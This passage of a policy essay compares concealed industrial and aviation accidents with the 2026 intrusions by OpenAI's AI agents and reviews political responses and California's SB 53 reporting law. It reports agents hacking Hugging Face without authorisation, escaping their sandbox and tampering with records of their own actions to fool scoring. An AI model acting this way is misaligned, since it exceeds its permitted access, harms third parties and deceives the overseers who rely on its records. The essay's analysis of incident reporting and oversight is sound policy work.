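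The Leningrad plant belonged to the ministry that made nuclear weapons. The Ministry of Energy was about to start reactors of the same type at Kursk and Chernobyl, but its representatives could neither join the investigation nor read its findings. Vitaly Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl, was there at the time. He went to the control room the next day but could not read the shift's log, because the director had forbidden staff to share such information with the other ministry. The official explanation was a factory defect in the fuel channel, and nobody has yet published the commission's findings.

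An RBMK is dangerous with too few control rods in the core. Its cooling water absorbs some neutrons, so if the water turns to steam, the chain reaction can speed up and boil more water. This effect is much stronger when most of the rods are out. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) concludes that the Leningrad accident exposed major weaknesses in the design but led to very limited changes at most. Yusov and colleagues cite research that describes a serious modernisation, with more control rods, automatic control of local power, and a rule that the equivalent of at least 15 rods must stay in the core. The accounts may differ mainly over what counts as serious, because none of these changes removed the reactor's tendency to surge when operators broke the rule.

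That rule did reach Chernobyl, but staff there and at other plants thought it was meant to help them keep power evenly distributed through the core, according to an account of the accident in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA supports this explanation, although it is convenient for the operators, who ran the reactor below the limit before it exploded in April 1986. The agency's experts found that the operators did not seem to know how strongly the number of rods affected the danger of a surge. The operators had received the instruction without the reason for it, which made it easier to treat as a technicality.

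A later warning did reach the plants, but it did not help. The RBMK's control rods had graphite sections below the parts that absorbed neutrons. When a fully withdrawn rod began to drop, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of its channel, so the chain reaction there briefly sped up. Engineers noticed this at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The organisation in charge told every RBMK plant that it intended to restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but it never imposed the restriction. In 1986, inserting the rods probably helped to destroy the Chernobyl reactor. So better communication in 1975 might not have been enough unless somebody had also had the power and the duty to make the plants act.

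Publicity did not guarantee reform either. Three Mile Island was known around the world, yet the IAEA found that the Soviet Union had not acted on its lessons about training and control rooms.

### A valve that stuck open in Ohio

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve opened at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio to reduce pressure and then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it, but a gauge showed the water level rising because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water towards the gauge. The operators thought they had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. They were lucky that the reactor was running at only about 9% of full power. After about 20 minutes they realised that the valve was still open, and they closed a second valve behind it.

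The plant reported this incident openly, and both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, investigated it. In February 1978, Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned in a memo that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core and damage the fuel. He wanted the company to tell operators at all its plants not to cut off emergency water too soon. Another department worried that his instructions might cause a different problem by filling the system completely with water, and the question went unanswered for months.

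Three Mile Island also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. When its relief valve stuck open in March 1979, with the reactor near full power, the operators misread the water level in the same way and cut the emergency water supply. The valve stayed open for more than two hours. The Kemeny Commission noted that Dunn had written his memo 13 months earlier and that it had not led to new instructions. It also found that such valves had stuck open nine times before at the company's plants.

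Some people had the information and understood it, but nobody was responsible for passing it to operators at other plants. After Three Mile Island, the regulator and the industry's new institute set up teams to search reports from every plant for problems that others might share.

### Six weeks before the crash

On the morning of 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was heading for Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud and strong wind. The *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975) by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the misunderstanding that killed all 92 people on board. A controller cleared the flight for its approach when it was 44 miles from the airport, without mentioning altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend straight to 1,800 feet. The side view on his chart showed that figure, but only for a point near the airport. The overhead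 view gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for the stretch the plane was flying. He noticed the higher figure on the way down and decided the clearance overrode it. The plane hit a mountain at about 1,670 feet.

A United Airlines crew had misread the same approach about six weeks earlier. They landed safely and realised from the chart afterwards that they had descended much too early. United had started a programme that January that let pilots report mistakes anonymously and without punishment, and the crew used it. The company talked to the control tower at Dulles, which is run by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and believed afterwards that controllers would issue the clearance closer to the airport in future and watch flights on radar when they had time. It also sent a notice to all its crews. Because several other United pilots had read the chart correctly, the company saw no need to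 recommend changes to the FAA.

United's programme had worked well inside the company, but other airlines' crews did not get the notice. The FAA had no formal system for pilots or controllers to report such dangerous procedures. Witnesses told the NTSB that people kept quiet about them for fear of punishment.

The missing report was only partly to blame. TWA had written to the FAA in July 1970 to warn that clearances without an altitude were potentially disastrous. The FAA promised a study. That December it told controllers to guard against the misunderstanding, but it cancelled the notice six months later. The NTSB listed as a contributing cause the FAA's failure to act on a problem it had known about for years. The FAA fixed much of this after the crash. It changed the rules on approach clearances and, according to the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, ordered airlines to fit a system that warns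 pilots when they are about to hit the ground.

### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

In the spring of 1975 the FAA set up a programme for reporting hazards. But the FAA could suspend a pilot's licence, so pilots had good reason to be wary of admitting mistakes to the agency. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

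Pilots, controllers and other aviation workers can send NASA a report with a detachable strip that gives their name. NASA's analysts can call them with questions before returning the strip as proof of the report. NASA keeps the account without the name. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the penalty if the person reported within ten days, had not acted deliberately and met a few other conditions. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. *Incident reporting*, a NASA paper on the system, explains how its planners came to make it voluntary, confidential and non-punitive.

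The waiver changes what a sensible pilot will do. Suppose the FAA has a 5% chance of discovering a mistake by itself, and the penalty is a 60-day suspension. Without the waiver, a pilot who keeps quiet would be suspended for three days on average, while one who confesses to the FAA could be suspended for all 60. With the waiver, a pilot who reports the mistake isn't suspended and no longer faces the 5% risk.

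According to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, the system received 1,464 reports in its first quarter of operation, and 1,407 of them contained information relevant to safety. NASA sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards and got responses to 108 of them from the FAA and others. By 1997 the system was receiving about 32,000 reports a year, most of them from pilots, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997).

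Immunity and confidentiality helped make people willing to report, but those people also had to trust whoever ran the system. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* gives much of the credit to an advisory committee drawn from the whole industry. Its members helped design the system from the beginning and argued for it within their own unions and associations. Pilots also had an unusually strong reason to want other people's mistakes reported, since they could be on board if a mistake was repeated.

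The bulletins would have mattered most in October 1974. A pilot's report no longer had to stay within the pilot's airline. NASA could pass on the lesson without naming anyone, and it publishes accounts with the identifying details removed. Other operators could therefore learn from a near miss without a scandal, press coverage or a passenger's death.

It is harder to say how many lives the system has saved. American flying became much safer for many reasons, including the ground-warning equipment, and NASA's *40 Years of Safer Aviation Through Reporting* describes ASRS as one of 185 information sources that the FAA and the industry use. NASA can't make the FAA act on a bulletin, so another warning like TWA's 1970 letter could still lead to no action. The system also exists because of a public disaster. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* reports that government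 and industry agreed on the need for it during the investigation of Flight 514.

AI developers seem to have shared a lesson privately at least once, through the testing company Irregular in July 2026. A permanent reporting system would face some difficulties that aviation did not. There are so few frontier developers that competitors could often guess who had sent an anonymous report. Employees may also fear their company more than the government, and a federal promise of immunity wouldn't stop the company from firing them. Even if the system worked perfectly, it might not make voters and legislators any more alarmed, so it would do little for a strategy that depends on a warning shot.

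### Does getting caught make the response stronger?

If a developer concealed an AI accident and was later found out, the accident could build more support for regulation than if the developer had announced it straight away. People who can't evaluate a reactor's design can still judge a company for lying, and a company that hid a problem can't easily claim afterwards that it thought the problem was trivial.

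In August 2002, Japanese regulators revealed that the Tokyo Electric Power Company had falsified inspection records at its nuclear plants for years, partly to hide cracks. The cracks had hurt nobody. The company's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 it had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks. The cracks alone would probably not have led to the resignations and shutdowns. But an inspector who had worked at one of the plants had told the government about the falsification two years before it became public. The inspections also did not prepare the company's Fukushima plant for the tsunami of 2011.

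After a cover-up is exposed, governments often concentrate on preventing another one rather than on reducing the danger that was hidden. The notification treaty after Chernobyl and the health regulations revised after SARS were useful reforms of this kind, but they did not make reactors safer or set rules for how laboratories handle viruses.

Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk count against the idea that exposing a concealed accident strengthens the response. By the time Moscow admitted what had happened, many of the officials responsible and some of the witnesses had retired or died, and the country had far more urgent problems. Sverdlovsk may have made Western governments more determined to get inspectors into Russia, but they did not get the access they most wanted.

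A secret also has to come out while there is still time to act. Let *a* be the chance that policy changes if a developer discloses an event promptly, *b* the chance if its concealment comes to light later, and *q* the chance that this happens in time. Concealment helps the strategy only if

$$q\,b > a$$

Suppose *a* is 0.2 and exposure of a cover-up doubles the chance of a policy change, so *b* is 0.4. Concealment would then make a policy change more likely only if the secret came out in time in more than half of cases. For a concealed event that affects nobody outside the company, the previous section used an illustrative 0.10 for that chance. At that figure, *b* would have to be more than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Outrage at a cover-up can strengthen the response to a particular event, but it would rarely make up for all the events that stay hidden.

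### The accidents that never came out

Historians can study only the concealed accidents that later surfaced, and these came to light under unusual circumstances. An exile wrote about Kyshtym, two pathologists preserved evidence of the Sverdlovsk accident, and the Soviet Union collapsed. The delays in the table therefore understate how long concealment lasts, because the table cannot include accidents that are still secret.

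Later disasters also distort which near misses become known. Few people outside the industry would remember Davis-Besse or the United flight if investigators of a worse accident had not looked for earlier ones. Suppose there are 1,000 unreported near misses and a disaster follows ten of them. Investigators find those ten, and another ten become known by chance. Half of the known cases then preceded a disaster, although the true share is 1%. It would be wrong to conclude from these histories that a concealed warning usually leads to catastrophe, or that sharing it would usually prevent one.

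The historical record also leaves out quiet successes. If a company concealed an accident but privately warned its competitors, and everyone fixed the fault, no later disaster would follow and historians would probably never learn of it. ASRS is unusual in recording events that normally stay hidden. The 1,407 useful reports from its first quarter described things that had gone wrong, or nearly had, and most would never have come to a crash investigator's attention. The count doesn't measure how often pilots make dangerous mistakes, because it includes only those who chose to report.

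## What followed the AI agent intrusions of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and the later disclosures about other developers were the first large test of the strategy of waiting for a warning shot.

By early December, politicians in both American parties had called the intrusions a warning, but Congress had not passed any safety rules for frontier developers. The table sorts the main responses by how much force they had and whether they began before the attack.

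| Response | Date | Kind of measure | Under way before July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Proposed federal law | Partly; its sponsors also cited Anthropic's Mythos models |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | Proposed federal law | Yes, as a draft of 4 June |
| Senator Hawley's inquiry | 10 September | Congressional investigation | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September | Proposed federal law | The idea, but not the bill |
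| UN Security Council briefing | 23 September | Discussion | Yes; the Council first met on AI in July 2023 |
| US–China incident channel | September | Agreement between governments, details unsettled in mid-November | Partly; the two held official talks on AI in May 2024 |
| Lawsuit over Hugging Face | 29 September | Court case against OpenAI | No |
| White House accord | 29 September | Voluntary promises | No |
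| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Confirmed 30 September | Investigation | Yes, according to Axios |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | From February 2025 | State legislation | Yes |
| House AI safety caucus | 19 November | Group of legislators, with no power to make rules | No |

By early December, none of the responses that began after the attack had put a new legal duty on a developer. Some of the others made news in September but had begun, or had precedents, before the July attack. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, had reportedly begun looking into AI developers before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council three years after an Anthropic co-founder had done so. Legislators introduced California's two bills on outside auditing of AI 17 months before the attack, although these, as state legislation,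 can bind companies in a way that the accord cannot.

### A bill within two days

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI said its agents were responsible. It would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. In certain emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do so. A company without a working switch could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored an order up to $20 million, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill would cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, according to Asianet Newsable's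 *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.

Two days is very little time to write a bill, so the sponsors may already have been preparing one. They also cited the Commerce Department's June restrictions on Anthropic's models. The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the same day, came out of a 269-page draft they had published seven weeks earlier (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), so it wasn't a product of the attack. Kingdon would expect legislators to attach proposals they already had to a new problem in this way.

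Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to the Kill Switch Act in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He said that, by most accounts, somebody had directed a system to do something and it had done it. This is only partly right, because OpenAI had given its agents hacking tasks but nobody had asked them to hack Hugging Face. His better objection is that he doubts the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop an intrusion. In July, OpenAI didn't link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it had ended, so a shutdown order from anyone would have come too late. Supporters of the bill answer that no law currently guarantees that a company can shut down its models. That is a reason to require a switch, but a switch would not have helped anyone notice the July attack.

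### Three weeks in September

More responses followed in the second week of September, after Congress returned from its August break. On 8 September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning over safety. Two days later, and 51 days after OpenAI's admission, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and other cases of AI models "going rogue". The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. Both senators cited the Hugging Face attack, but ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) noted that lawmakers also appeared to be responding to Coxon's resignation.

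Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. In October 2025, before the intrusions, an open letter had already called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence broadly. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of its criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down, and to get into secured systems without authorisation, which OpenAI's agents had already done in July. Whether the ban would cover existing models depends on how many of the criteria a system has to meet.

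Ten representatives from both parties wrote to the House leaders on 15 September, asking them to take up AI legislation immediately. "The Congress may not receive another warning shot," they warned, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that their evidence came largely from the outside review that METR and Redwood Research had published in August, including its finding that agents had tampered with records of their own actions.

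The intrusions did not give any AI bill enough support to move through Congress. President Trump had called the issue a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies could "self-police". In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Republican senators said that they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that week. On 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the coming recess and hold a vote on AI. He instead let members leave a day early, and they were not due back until after the November election.

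Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September. Altman had declined to attend. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told the senators, "These are our warning shots." Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the discussion soon turned to money and China. Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems do. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that criminal statutes usually require proof of intent, which is hard to apply to an autonomous system. He urged Congress to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when agents injure or kill people or damage critical infrastructure.

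Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked why China's government, which tightly controls the internet and social media, would let AI agents operate unchecked in its economy. Gallego's point addresses only part of the concern, because a government can control its own agents and still build more capable ones as fast as it can.

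The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that the Hugging Face attack broke the state's existing computer-access law. The group is seeking an injunction against unauthorised access to other people's systems, but no damages. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit". If the group wins, the order would bind only OpenAI and would forbid conduct that the group says is already illegal.

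### Six companies promise to police themselves

On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed an accord with Trump at the White House. They agreed, among other things, to have independent auditors check whether their systems work as intended. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* points out that the accord states no consequences for a company that doesn't comply. When American nuclear companies began to police themselves after Three Mile Island, a federal regulator already had binding powers over them, but no American agency has comparable powers over frontier AI developers.

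The accord leaves room for later regulation, but it also gave opponents of a law an argument, since the companies were now visibly doing what Johnson had said they could do by themselves. Despite the alarm, the administration still treated the AI race as a priority. In early October, when Reuters asked how the president was handling AI, a White House official mentioned a new task force and said its job was to make sure that "America continues to lead the world".

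### What voters already thought

Polls that repeat a question mostly don't show that the intrusions persuaded many doubters. Reuters/Ipsos surveyed 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters, over six days ending on 5 October. Of the voters, 62% said AI could get out of control and endanger the future of humankind. Roughly the same share had said so in August 2025, eleven months before the Hugging Face attack. On another repeated question, the share calling AI's effect negative rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September. If each poll had about 1,500 respondents, sampling error alone could account for a change of up to 3.5 points.

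In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, the share of voters who think the government should not use AI to choose targets for military strikes did rise, from 49% to 57%. But the intrusions had nothing to do with military targets, and American military action against Iran was an issue in the same election campaign, which gave voters a more obvious reason to think about air strikes.

By June, Americans already overwhelmingly had a negative view of AI, although they were using it more than ever, according to a Pew Research survey (Landymore, 2026, *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*). A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that half of Americans feared that they or somebody in their household could lose a job because of AI (London Mercury, *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*).

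None of this shows that the public ignored the intrusions. According to these figures, most American voters already thought that AI might endanger humanity, so the intrusions could only have made the issue more urgent for them, and a question about belief doesn't measure urgency. This differs from the usual view among people in AI safety, who describe the public as doubters whom a shock has to convince.

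In an AP-NORC survey in September, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. CBS and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely, partly because they thought the country needed it to compete. These results fit Amodei's position fairly well but give little support for a worldwide halt.

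In an October poll for ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33% a high risk of human extinction (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). There are no earlier figures to compare these with, but they are what one would expect if people took the intrusions more as a warning of further intrusions than of extinction, a much larger danger.

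The 33% and the 62% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll are answers to different questions, one about whether AI *could* endanger humanity and the other about whether the risk is *high*. Anyone who cites a single poll as a measure of public fear should say which question it used.

### The midterms

On 3 November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This is the best evidence that voters' worries about AI mattered when they voted. But because the question combined AI with data centres, the result doesn't distinguish voters who feared that AI agents would escape from those who feared higher electricity bills.

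The campaign was much more about data centres than about the intrusions. The Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans had all made opposition to data centres part of their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that majorities in every Senate battleground, and among Republicans, opposed having a data centre nearby, but that other issues mattered more. Exit polls from CBS News (2026) point to inflation, household finances and dislike of Trump as the main reasons for the result, so the Democrats might well have won even if the Hugging Face incident had never become known.

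Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. This fits Birkland's point about concentrated harm, because people who live near a data centre know they are the ones affected, while almost nobody can say how the attack on Hugging Face hurt them.

Sixteen days after the election, three House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Representative George Whitesides' announcement, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), calls it the first caucus in Congress to concentrate on AI safety and cites the OpenAI and Anthropic intrusions as the reason Congress needs to understand these risks better. The caucus plans to promote safety bills and to have developers and other experts brief members after serious incidents. Seven of its 26 founding members were Republicans, which Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch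 new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. Moran, one of the three co-chairs, brings the number of Republicans to eight.

Eight is far fewer than the number needed to override a presidential veto. From January, a bill that every Democrat supports will still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most legislation takes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so even with every Democrat in favor, it would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if everybody voted.

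### Sorting out the causes

The intrusions happened in a year when Americans had several other reasons to worry about AI. Fear for jobs and anger about data centres explain the public's mood and some of the election results, but both existed in June, and neither would lead a legislator to demand a shutdown switch. The resignation and the developers' own calls for a slowdown better explain the timing of the response in Congress. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that several new bipartisan efforts appeared in the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out, and that their warnings revived bills already in Congress.

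The influence of the intrusions is clearest in the content of the proposals. By mid-November, members of Congress had bills or plans to make developers liable when their agents hack somebody, to set security standards for agents, and to require companies to report a loss of control. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote in September that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do. They had introduced their own bill to test advanced AI a year earlier, so they must have had few doubts themselves, but they evidently thought the incidents were the argument most likely to persuade their colleagues.

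These causes also overlap. Amodei gave the attack by OpenAI's agents as one of his reasons for wanting to slow down, and his call then became news itself. Some of the apparent influence of company insiders was therefore the influence of the events of July, passed on several weeks later by people whom reporters and politicians listened to. It would be hard to say how much.

The Nvidia scandal came too late to explain any of this. On 29 October, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a woman close to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang admitted an affair with her, resigned on 12 November, and returned eleven days later after Trump lobbied the board. In those weeks the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad, and added seven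 Asian companies to its list of firms subject to export restrictions.

Johnson, who in September wanted AI companies to regulate themselves, supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. So did Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House. Congress had been considering such restrictions for some time, and a scandal helped them advance, much as the elixir deaths helped the drug bill of 1938. But the restrictions are meant to keep American chips from China, and do nothing to stop an American company's agents from breaking out of a test.

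### Did the warning work?

There is a fair case that the intrusions worked as a warning shot. Before July, most of the evidence that AI agents might escape their developers' control came from laboratory tests, which were easy to dismiss. By November, members of both parties treated the problem as real, several bills covered incident reporting and emergency shutdown powers, and the next congressional majority was promising to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Nat Purser, who works on American policy for an organisation that supports AI audits, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic about federal regulation than she had been a year before. It is still early, since only about four and a half months separate OpenAI's admission from early December. Even the 1938 drug law took eight months, and Birkland allows two years.

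The counterargument is that the response so far has been mainly talk. Congress had not voted on a major safety bill, and in early December its members still disagreed about which ideas a final law should include and whether it should override state laws. Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead with the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Lau and colleagues note that some of the Democrats who expect to lead committees were lobbying against a special committee on AI because it would take work away from their own, a motive that even members who consider AI dangerous could have.

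The sceptical reading fits 2026 better, but that doesn't show that the intrusions were too small or that people misread them. Proposals existed, and 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted stricter regulation. As after Sandy Hook, the people in office stood in the way. An election has since removed some of them, which didn't happen in the months after Sandy Hook, but Trump keeps his veto until January 2029. That may be too late for AI policy. Hobbhahn told the Senate hearing that frontier developers could build fully automated AI researchers within two years.

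A larger shock could still change Trump's mind. His administration's shutdown of Anthropic's models in June shows that he accepts some uses of government power over AI companies. In September he boasted of the "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power the government already had over them. He seems to object to rules that would bind him as well as the companies, or that might slow the industry down.

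### If Hugging Face had noticed nothing

The political events of these months depended on Hugging Face's security team noticing the intrusion. Most of the other known victims missed theirs. If Hugging Face had missed it too, OpenAI might still have found out from its own alert on 19 July.

The Australian case is the nearest thing to evidence of what OpenAI would have done next, because OpenAI knew about an intrusion that the victim had not noticed. OpenAI told the agency 29 days after recording the incident, and the public learned of it about two weeks later. On the same timetable, Hugging Face would have learned of the attack around 18 August, and the public would have learned in early September if Hugging Face was willing to talk. Even that may be too optimistic, because Congress and the press were already asking about OpenAI's agents when it handled the Australian breach. Without that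 pressure, OpenAI could have taken longer or said nothing.

Without OpenAI's announcement, Lieu and Moran would have had no escaped agents to cite on 23 July. Anthropic might never have found its own cases, and the other developers might not have heard about theirs. Amodei would have lacked one of the two main reasons he gave for slowing down. Hawley would have had nothing to investigate, and the ten representatives would have had no review by METR and Redwood to quote.

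Much would have been the same without the intrusions. The FRONTIER Act, the California bills and, if Axios is right, the trade commission's inquiry were already under way. People would still have worried about their jobs and voted on data centres and the cost of living. Coxon might have resigned anyway, since his complaint was that the companies cared more about beating one another than about safety. American politics in late 2026 would still have been hostile to AI, but there would have been much less reason to focus on agents that escape.

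Senator Andy Kim, the senior Democrat at Hawley's hearing, worried that many incidents may never become public. The ten representatives complained that they had to rely on what companies chose to disclose. The new House caucus will have the same problem, because it can arrange briefings only on incidents that somebody has reported.

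## Laws that require developers to report internal incidents

NASA's reporting system for pilots is voluntary, and it works because pilots gain something by reporting their own mistakes. AI developers usually gain much less, so several governments have made some reports compulsory. An incident reporting duty legally requires a developer to tell an authority about specified safety events. Authorities can then learn of events that no victim has noticed and that the company wouldn't have disclosed voluntarily, but only if the company notices the event and obeys the law.

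Anyone drafting a reporting law has to settle five points. The first is which events developers must report. If the list is too narrow, it will miss alarming events, and if it is too broad, officials will get so many trivial reports that they stop reading them. The second is the deadline, and when it starts matters more than how long it is. A company given 15 days from discovery has no duty to report during the weeks when it doesn't yet understand what its agents are doing, as OpenAI didn't in early July 2026. The third is who receives the report, since the recipient needs staff who can understand it and some power to act on it. The last two are whether anyone outside government will see the report and what a company faces if it doesn't file one.

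### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 applies to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

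The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A loss of control over a model causes death or bodily injury.
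- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

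The first three kinds of incident all require harm, often harm that would be hard to hide. Only the deception clause can apply to an event that hurts nobody and stays inside the company, so it matters most for the incidents outsiders are least likely to discover.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but the agency is required to review only developers' reports.

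SB 53 also covers developers' internal use of their models. Large developers must send the OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This gives officials more than Executive Order 14409 does, although they see only the company's summary of its own assessment. The public doesn't receive these summaries. Developers must publish a report on a new model when they deploy it, but the Act defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company doesn't need a public report.

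The state attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

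### Who may blow the whistle

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing or contractually silencing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a covered employee sues and shows that reporting probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove, to a higher standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

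A covered employee is one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility to this group. An engineer in another department who noticed agents passing messages might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report legal violations. People at Irregular, the testing company involved in several of the 2026 intrusions, would not be the developer's employees.

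The Act protects employees who report to the attorney general, to federal authorities, or to managers or colleagues with authority to deal with the problem. It doesn't protect an employee who goes to a journalist, so it does little to make it safer for employees to inform the public.

### Why the Hugging Face attack didn't count

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been hurt, and nobody claimed $1 billion of damage. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also didn't cover the Anthropic and Meta cases or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

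KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives as a further reason that the Act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the Act excludes only deception in tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. The agents tampered with records of their own actions, so one could argue that the deception clause applied. A company could answer that the agents were trying to fool a scoring system and did nothing that materially raised the risk of 50 deaths. The company decides this first, because the OES normally receives a report only if the company thinks one is due.

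Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The trigger for reporting is so high that a year without reports would prove very little, since it could mean that nothing serious had happened or that companies had read the definition in their own favour.

Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack, and its wording supports this. The bill would have required developers to report a model's autonomous behaviour within 72 hours if no user had requested the behaviour and it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Companies could still have disputed whether the risk had increased, but the reporting requirement didn't depend on anyone being injured.

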